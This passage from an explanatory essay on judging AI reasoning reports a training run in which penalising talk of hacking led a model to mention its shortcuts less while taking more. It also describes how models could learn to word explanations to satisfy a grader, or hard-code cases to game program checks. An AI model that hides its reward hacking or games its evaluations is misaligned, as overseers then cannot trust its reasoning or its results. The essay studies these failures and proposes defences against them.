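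The 61% figure measures vocabulary, and it exaggerates how much less often the model disclosed its shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it mentioned fell by a little over a quarter, from 88.8% to 63.6%. Still, anyone who judged the run by its reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it was taking more.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. The model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking. Because the comparison concerns what the model wrote, it isn't evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking. The run was also small and did not produce a released model.

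The same thing could happen with grid puzzles. Suppose a developer rewards a model for correct grids that come with the intended rule. A model that solves the largest-shape puzzle by comparing colour numbers could learn to compare sizes, or it could keep comparing colour numbers and learn to write "keep the largest shape". Either change would earn the full reward, but the second would change only the wording. o3 produced 99 correct grids without stating the intended rule. If it had learned to write the intended rule for all of them, its score for getting both the grid and the rule right would have risen from 55.0% to 75.6% without any change in how it solved the puzzles.

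Training on explanations can also help. Barrett and colleagues' network solved more matrix puzzles after it had learned to label the relations in them. Some developers now reward the reasoning itself. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which a model judge checks an answer against a list of requirements and credits each to a particular step. On 664 such requirements, the judge agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time about whether the answer met them (a kappa of 0.76). When both named a step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. A model trained for long enough against such a judge has many chances to learn what the judge rewards, even where human annotators would disagree.

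Once a model has trained on graded explanations, a good explanation is weaker evidence of how the model works, even if the training improved its reasoning. Programs are more reliable evidence because the program produces the grid, so a model can't change one without changing the other. A model can still game the evaluation by writing a program with a separate case for each demonstration. PotARCin's other tasks have a similar weakness. Beger and colleagues noticed that models often passed two of them by producing the simplest valid example they could.

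The best protection is to keep some tests out of training. A developer who rewards stated rules could still use the colour-code swap as a private check. If the model states the intended rule more often as training proceeds but still chooses the highest colour number after the swap, only its explanations have improved.

### When the answer is enough

Sometimes the evaluator doesn't need an explanation. For example, a proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. If it accepts a proof, the theorem is true, whether the prover understood the subject, tried many combinations or copied the idea from someone else. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, but they can do that without an explanation from the prover.

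In a few other tasks, the answer also contains everything needed to check it. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, or a completed timetable by looking for clashes.

A correct ARC grid shows the right output for only one input, which is enough if that grid is all someone needs. Using the solver's rule on other inputs requires evidence that the rule works on them too. A verifier program can often provide this evidence by testing the rule, written as code, on hundreds of new grids.

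Even a checked proof shows only that its theorem is true, which does not establish that the system could prove another. To test that, an examiner would have to set more theorems, and would face the same choice between adding harder problems and asking how the system solved the first one.
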